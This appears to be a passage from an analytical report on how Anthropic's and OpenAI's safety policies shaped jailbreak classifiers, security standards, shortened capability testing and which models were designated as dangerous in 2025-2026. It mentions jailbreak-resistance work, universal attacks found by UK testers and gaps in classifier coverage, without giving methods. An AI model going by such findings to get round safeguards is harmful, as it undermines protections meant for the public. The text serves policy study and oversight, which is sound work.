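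Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without something very much like the policy. Researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers largely because the policy created pressure to resist jailbreaks. But he attributes more of the success to coordination. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the live product, keep their running costs low, and update the classifiers and product together. Other staff had to answer customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who should get exemptions, and make sure that partners ran the same classifiers on their own platforms.

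Many of these people were busy and had their own opinions about what was dangerous. Because leadership had publicly committed the company to the goal, anyone whose plans endangered it met resistance and might have to take the matter to senior staff. Karnofsky thinks that without this pressure only some people would have cared about robustness, and the result would have been weak.

He calls the success partial because he is quite unsure it was worth the effort. Anthropic became highly robust on a few topics, and it might have done more good by becoming somewhat robust on many.

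The UK AI Security Institute found that one model was far harder to jailbreak on biology than on another subject, which fits his account. But its developer might have done the extra work without a written policy, since a biological attack would also be a commercial and legal disaster for the company.

Karnofsky wrote his account before Anthropic revealed that its classifiers had not run on its contractors' conversations for eleven months. He gives the policy the most credit for getting many teams to apply the same protections everywhere, and the failure happened in that kind of work. The policy may have greatly improved coordination and still left a large gap.

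He also helped write the May 2025 safeguards report. Gathering the evidence in one place made it much easier for staff to see the biggest weaknesses. Afterwards, when someone proposed changing a classifier or granting an exemption, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain it in the next update. This benefit came from having to publish the reasoning and did not depend on a threat to stop a release.

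Anthropic made similar claims for its policy when it announced version 3. It had hoped the policy would be an internal "forcing function", something that compels people to act, and judged that this had worked. To comply with the Deployment Standard, it had developed increasingly accurate classifiers, and it had put ASL-3 in place "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". It also noted that some other companies had since built similar classifiers against biological weapons.

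Anthropic gave no figures for those costs, and it was making the case for a new policy that relies on the same mechanism. But it also admitted to failures, which makes its claim of success somewhat more believable. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade governments and rivals that the risk was real. Instead, its models had entered a "zone of ambiguity", in which it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low but could not show that it was high.

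### Why he calls security a mixed result

Karnofsky is less satisfied with the policy's effect on security. He thinks it was good that the policy led Anthropic to build up its security capacity, but says it also concentrated effort on a few measures, especially the limits on outgoing data. He considers those limits a reasonable bet, but he worries that the company neglected "unsexy" security work, the many small improvements that protect against a wide range of attacks.

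He also reports that staff disagreed about what the ASL-3 Security Standard was asking for:

| What some staff believed the goal was | Karnofsky's judgement |
|---|---|
| Even technically skilled employees with authorised access to the weights could not steal them | Unrealistic in the time the company had |
| Protection that did not have to withstand such employees | Probably met, even without measures such as the limits on outgoing data |

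Karnofsky's remark bears on the change of 14 May 2025, which removed employees with access from the standard. Greenblatt had suspected that Anthropic's controls met the new wording but not the old. Karnofsky does not say so, and he does not date the disagreement. But the old wording promised to mitigate "most insider risk", which gave the staff who held the stricter view some basis for it. If they were right, then by Karnofsky's own estimate of what was realistic, Anthropic could not have met the old wording by release day. His remark is the strongest support that anyone at Anthropic has given to Greenblatt's suspicion, and he had no obvious reason to make it unless he believed it.

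If Karnofsky's other judgement is right and Anthropic could meet the easier goal without the new limits on outgoing data, those limits gave extra protection but did not determine whether the company complied. He was describing the position in February 2026, however, and the company's other controls may have been weaker nine months earlier.

### The promise to define ASL-4

On the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the journalist Garrison Lovely accused it of dropping an earlier commitment. His Obsolete article, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, quoted the 2023 policy in which Anthropic promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". The aim was for the company to always know what the next level required before it might need those protections. Anthropic had now reached ASL-3, but its policy contained no public definition of the ASL-4 protections.

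Anthropic gave him three replies:

- The 2023 policy was "outdated", because a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked.
- The company had a defined process for changing the policy. The board had to approve changes, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust.
- The current policy did define the capability thresholds that would trigger ASL-4.

Lovely replied to the last point that the original commitment had been more specific. Anthropic had promised that, before training an ASL-3 model, it would define both the thresholds and the "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model was approaching them. The current policy had only high-level thresholds. He also corrected his article, which had said that the company's page of policy changes did not mention the removal, by adding that a marked-up copy linked from the page did discuss it. A reader pointed out that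 Anthropic had replaced the promise with one to revisit its thresholds once it reached a new level.

Lovely disclosed that he had received funding from the Omidyar Network, which had also invested in Anthropic. If anything, this connection would have given him a reason to be lenient toward the company. His main claim depends on published texts that anyone can compare, so readers need to take little on trust.

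He was largely right on the facts, and later statements support him. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it had left the later levels "largely undefined" and had hoped to fill them in as it learned more. But the example is poor evidence that a release date forced the company's decision in May 2025, because Anthropic had dropped the promise seven months earlier, before it warned that its next model might need ASL-3.

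The missing definition affected what would happen at the next threshold, but it did not weaken any protection on Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had concluded did not need ASL-4. Perrigo reported in May 2025 that Anthropic considered itself still vulnerable to nation-state-level attackers and aimed to have defences able to deter them by the time it needed ASL-4. In February 2026 Anthropic stopped treating that level of security as something it would achieve whatever its rivals did. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that security against state-level theft now appeared only among the company's recommendations for the whole industry.

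### Shorter tests at OpenAI

Reports of pressure at OpenAI mostly concern the time it allowed for testing models. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given its staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its latest models, and that its testing had become less thorough. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) and an article in Windows Central repeated the story, but they rely on the same eight people and so do not independently confirm it.

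*Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, a summary in The Decoder, reported that testers had six months with GPT-4 and days with o3. OpenAI had promised to test how much a model could help an attacker after further training on dangerous material, but it had done this only with older, less capable models. A former technical employee also criticised the company for testing unfinished versions of models and then releasing later ones.

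Johannes Heidecke, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI credited automated tests for part of the time saved and said the versions it tested were almost identical to those it released. Automation could explain some of the time saved, but it could not replace the special training tests, which require custom data and outside experts.

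The report is hard to dismiss as one person's grievance because it had eight sources. But they were anonymous, and the tests they described measured what models could do, not whether safeguards worked. The report therefore does not show that OpenAI rushed the safeguards on ChatGPT agent, which the UK AI Security Institute tested in four rounds of attacks before release. It does cast doubt on OpenAI's decisions about which models needed High safeguards, because a short test without extra training of the model is more likely to miss a dangerous ability than to indicate one that isn't there.

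Another former employee told Lovely that safety procedures at OpenAI had been "very siloed", and that even from inside it was hard to tell what the company had promised, whether it had kept the promise or who was responsible. When Lovely asked OpenAI about the shorter tests, a spokesperson referred him to the new version of its Preparedness Framework.

### One release that did wait

In July 2025, days before it released ChatGPT agent, OpenAI postponed an open-weight model for safety reasons. The model was not one of the designated models, and anyone would be able to download its weights once it was released. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company needed time to "run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas", as BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* reported. He had planned to launch it the following week and gave no new date. Aidan Clark, the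 company's head of research for the model, explained the delay by saying "This one can't be deprecated", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

OpenAI could not have monitored, patched or withdrawn a model once people had downloaded it. It could do all three with ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, and it released both with some work unfinished. OpenAI seems to have been more willing to launch because it could fix problems later, which is reasonable as long as the fixes come before an attacker gets what he needs.

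No similar delay is publicly known for any of the four designated models, although OpenAI and Anthropic had both allowed for one. Either the safeguards were ready in time or the requirements were loose enough for the companies to judge them met, and the absence of a delay doesn't show which.

### A resignation from the safeguards team

Mrinank Sharma, who headed Anthropic's safeguards research team and was lead author of the first study of Constitutional Classifiers, resigned in February 2026. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk* reported that he left on the 9th, about two weeks before the company announced its new policy. He wrote to colleagues that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, both in himself and in the organisation, where staff faced "pressures to set aside what matters most".

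Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) presented this as a complaint about pressure on the safety team. The passage of the letter quoted in NE Herald's *'World in peril’* (2026) is broader, and the article notes that he cited no specific incident or decision. Few people knew more about how Anthropic built its classifiers, so a specific complaint from him would have been strong evidence. Without one, the letter is evidence that a senior member of the safeguards staff felt pressure, but not that the pressure weakened the protections on any model.

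### The incentive not to reach a threshold

Karnofsky is more specific about the pressure he felt, which began after ASL-3. Under the old policy, a model that reached the next thresholds would have required protections that he thought Anthropic could not plausibly build in time. The company would then have had to pause development, perhaps for years, or release its models only in very limited settings. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to say that the protections were on track. He does not think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

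Williams and Freund cite this perverse incentive as one of the main justifications for version 3. When a finding would have severe consequences for the company, the people who make it have a reason to avoid it. Removing the commitment to pause made it easier for Anthropic to admit that a model might be dangerous. Williams and Freund thought it better to be honest about such limits than to keep commitments the company would not follow.

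Their first reaction was rather negative, mainly because dropping the commitment makes it more likely that Anthropic will deploy models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after looking more closely at the new Risk Reports and the public list of safety goals. But these still rely largely on Anthropic's own reporting, and the two wrote that the company would for now be "grading its own homework". Both work outside Anthropic and could not see its internal decisions. Their account of the incentive comes from Anthropic and Karnofsky, so it does not independently corroborate his.

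They also point out that the old commitments were less firm than many people believed. A footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent measures. Habryka recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Anthropic did not announce that it was using the footnote for Claude Opus 4. It put the ASL-3 protections in place although, in Greenblatt's view, its rivals had models that were about as dangerous and much less well protected. This is some of the better evidence that the policy had an effect in May 2025.

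In the discussion of Greenblatt's criticism that month, one participant predicted that if Anthropic could not meet its own standard, its leaders would use leeway in the policy's wording, edit the policy in ways they could defend, or openly loosen it and explain that other companies took worse precautions. The new policy of February 2026 came close to the last of these. Anthropic remained committed to its ASL-3 protections, which it had already built, regardless of its rivals, but made most of the stronger protections it had once promised conditional on what others did.

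### The models that nobody designated

The same incentive makes the 2025 designations hard to interpret. A developer loses little by treating a model as dangerous when the safeguards are nearly finished. If they are months away, the same decision means a delay, a restricted release or a breach of the developer's own policy. Developers who respond to that difference, even unintentionally, will designate mainly the models they are ready to protect, so the designated models will be a favourable sample for judging whether safeguards were ready.

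The effect could be large. Suppose that a share r of all the models near a threshold have adequate safeguards, that developers designate such a model with probability a, and that they designate a model without adequate safeguards with probability b. The share of designated models with adequate safeguards is then

r·a / (r·a + (1 − r)·b)

In an invented example, half of all models have adequate safeguards, and developers designate 90 per cent of those but only 20 per cent of the rest. About 82 per cent of the designated models would then have adequate safeguards, so someone who studied only those models would greatly overestimate how well prepared the industry was. Nobody knows the real figures, but models released without a designation offer a partial check.

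Greenblatt thought in May 2025 that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely as Claude Opus 4 to cross the ASL-3 threshold, and that both had much worse protections. He also doubted that Anthropic could rule out Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model it released on the same day as Opus 4, crossing the threshold.

| Model | The developer's position | What is known about its misuse safeguards |
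|---|---|---|
| o3 | OpenAI rated it below High | Early versions of the High safeguards by June 2025; British testers found seven universal attacks |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind did not treat it as having reached the biological threshold | Very little published |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic released it under ASL-2 | No ASL-3 classifiers |

The developers had reasons for these decisions. OpenAI had argued until April 2025 that its models were too limited to be dangerous, and it had no rule like Anthropic's for uncertain cases. Under that rule, Anthropic's decision to keep Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 was a claim that the model was far enough below the threshold. Google DeepMind first reported an alert for biological and chemical weapons with Deep Think. That spring, it published the safety report on its flagship model weeks after releasing the model, and according to Obsolete the first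 version had little detail.

Greenblatt relied on published results and did not have the developers' internal tests. He thought the evidence was too weak to rule out the danger for any of these models, because they already did much better than expert virologists on some of the best available proxy tasks. His argument supports treating the danger as uncertain for all of them, but does not show that they were equally dangerous.

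The most useful comparison is between o3 and ChatGPT agent, because OpenAI made both decisions, three months apart. According to an outside analyst, the two scored about the same on OpenAI's tests for dangerous abilities, but OpenAI designated only the agent, whose safeguards it had repaired by then. Selection would produce this pattern, but there are innocent explanations too. The agent could browse the web and run code, which may make it more useful to an attacker than its scores indicate. OpenAI may also have become more cautious after Anthropic's decision in May.

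Two facts count against a strong version of the argument. OpenAI had put early versions of its safeguards on o3 before it was obliged to, so a model without the designation could still have protections. Anthropic says it decided to apply ASL-3 protections to its next model before it knew whether the model would need them. In that case the safeguards did not influence the designation, but they could still have influenced the release date, because Anthropic could delay the launch until it judged them ready.

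Undesignated models also limit what the protections on designated ones can achieve, because an attacker who finds Claude Opus 4 well guarded can switch to a model of similar ability with weaker safeguards. If Greenblatt was right about o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the ASL-3 protections made Anthropic's own product safer in May 2025 but did less to stop a determined novice from getting help somewhere.

A fairer test of the policies would be a model that clearly crossed a threshold while its safeguards were far from ready, but no developer reported one in 2025. The nearest case came as Anthropic approached ASL-4. By Karnofsky's account, the company saw no way to build the required protections in time, and it rewrote its policy before it declared that any model needed them.
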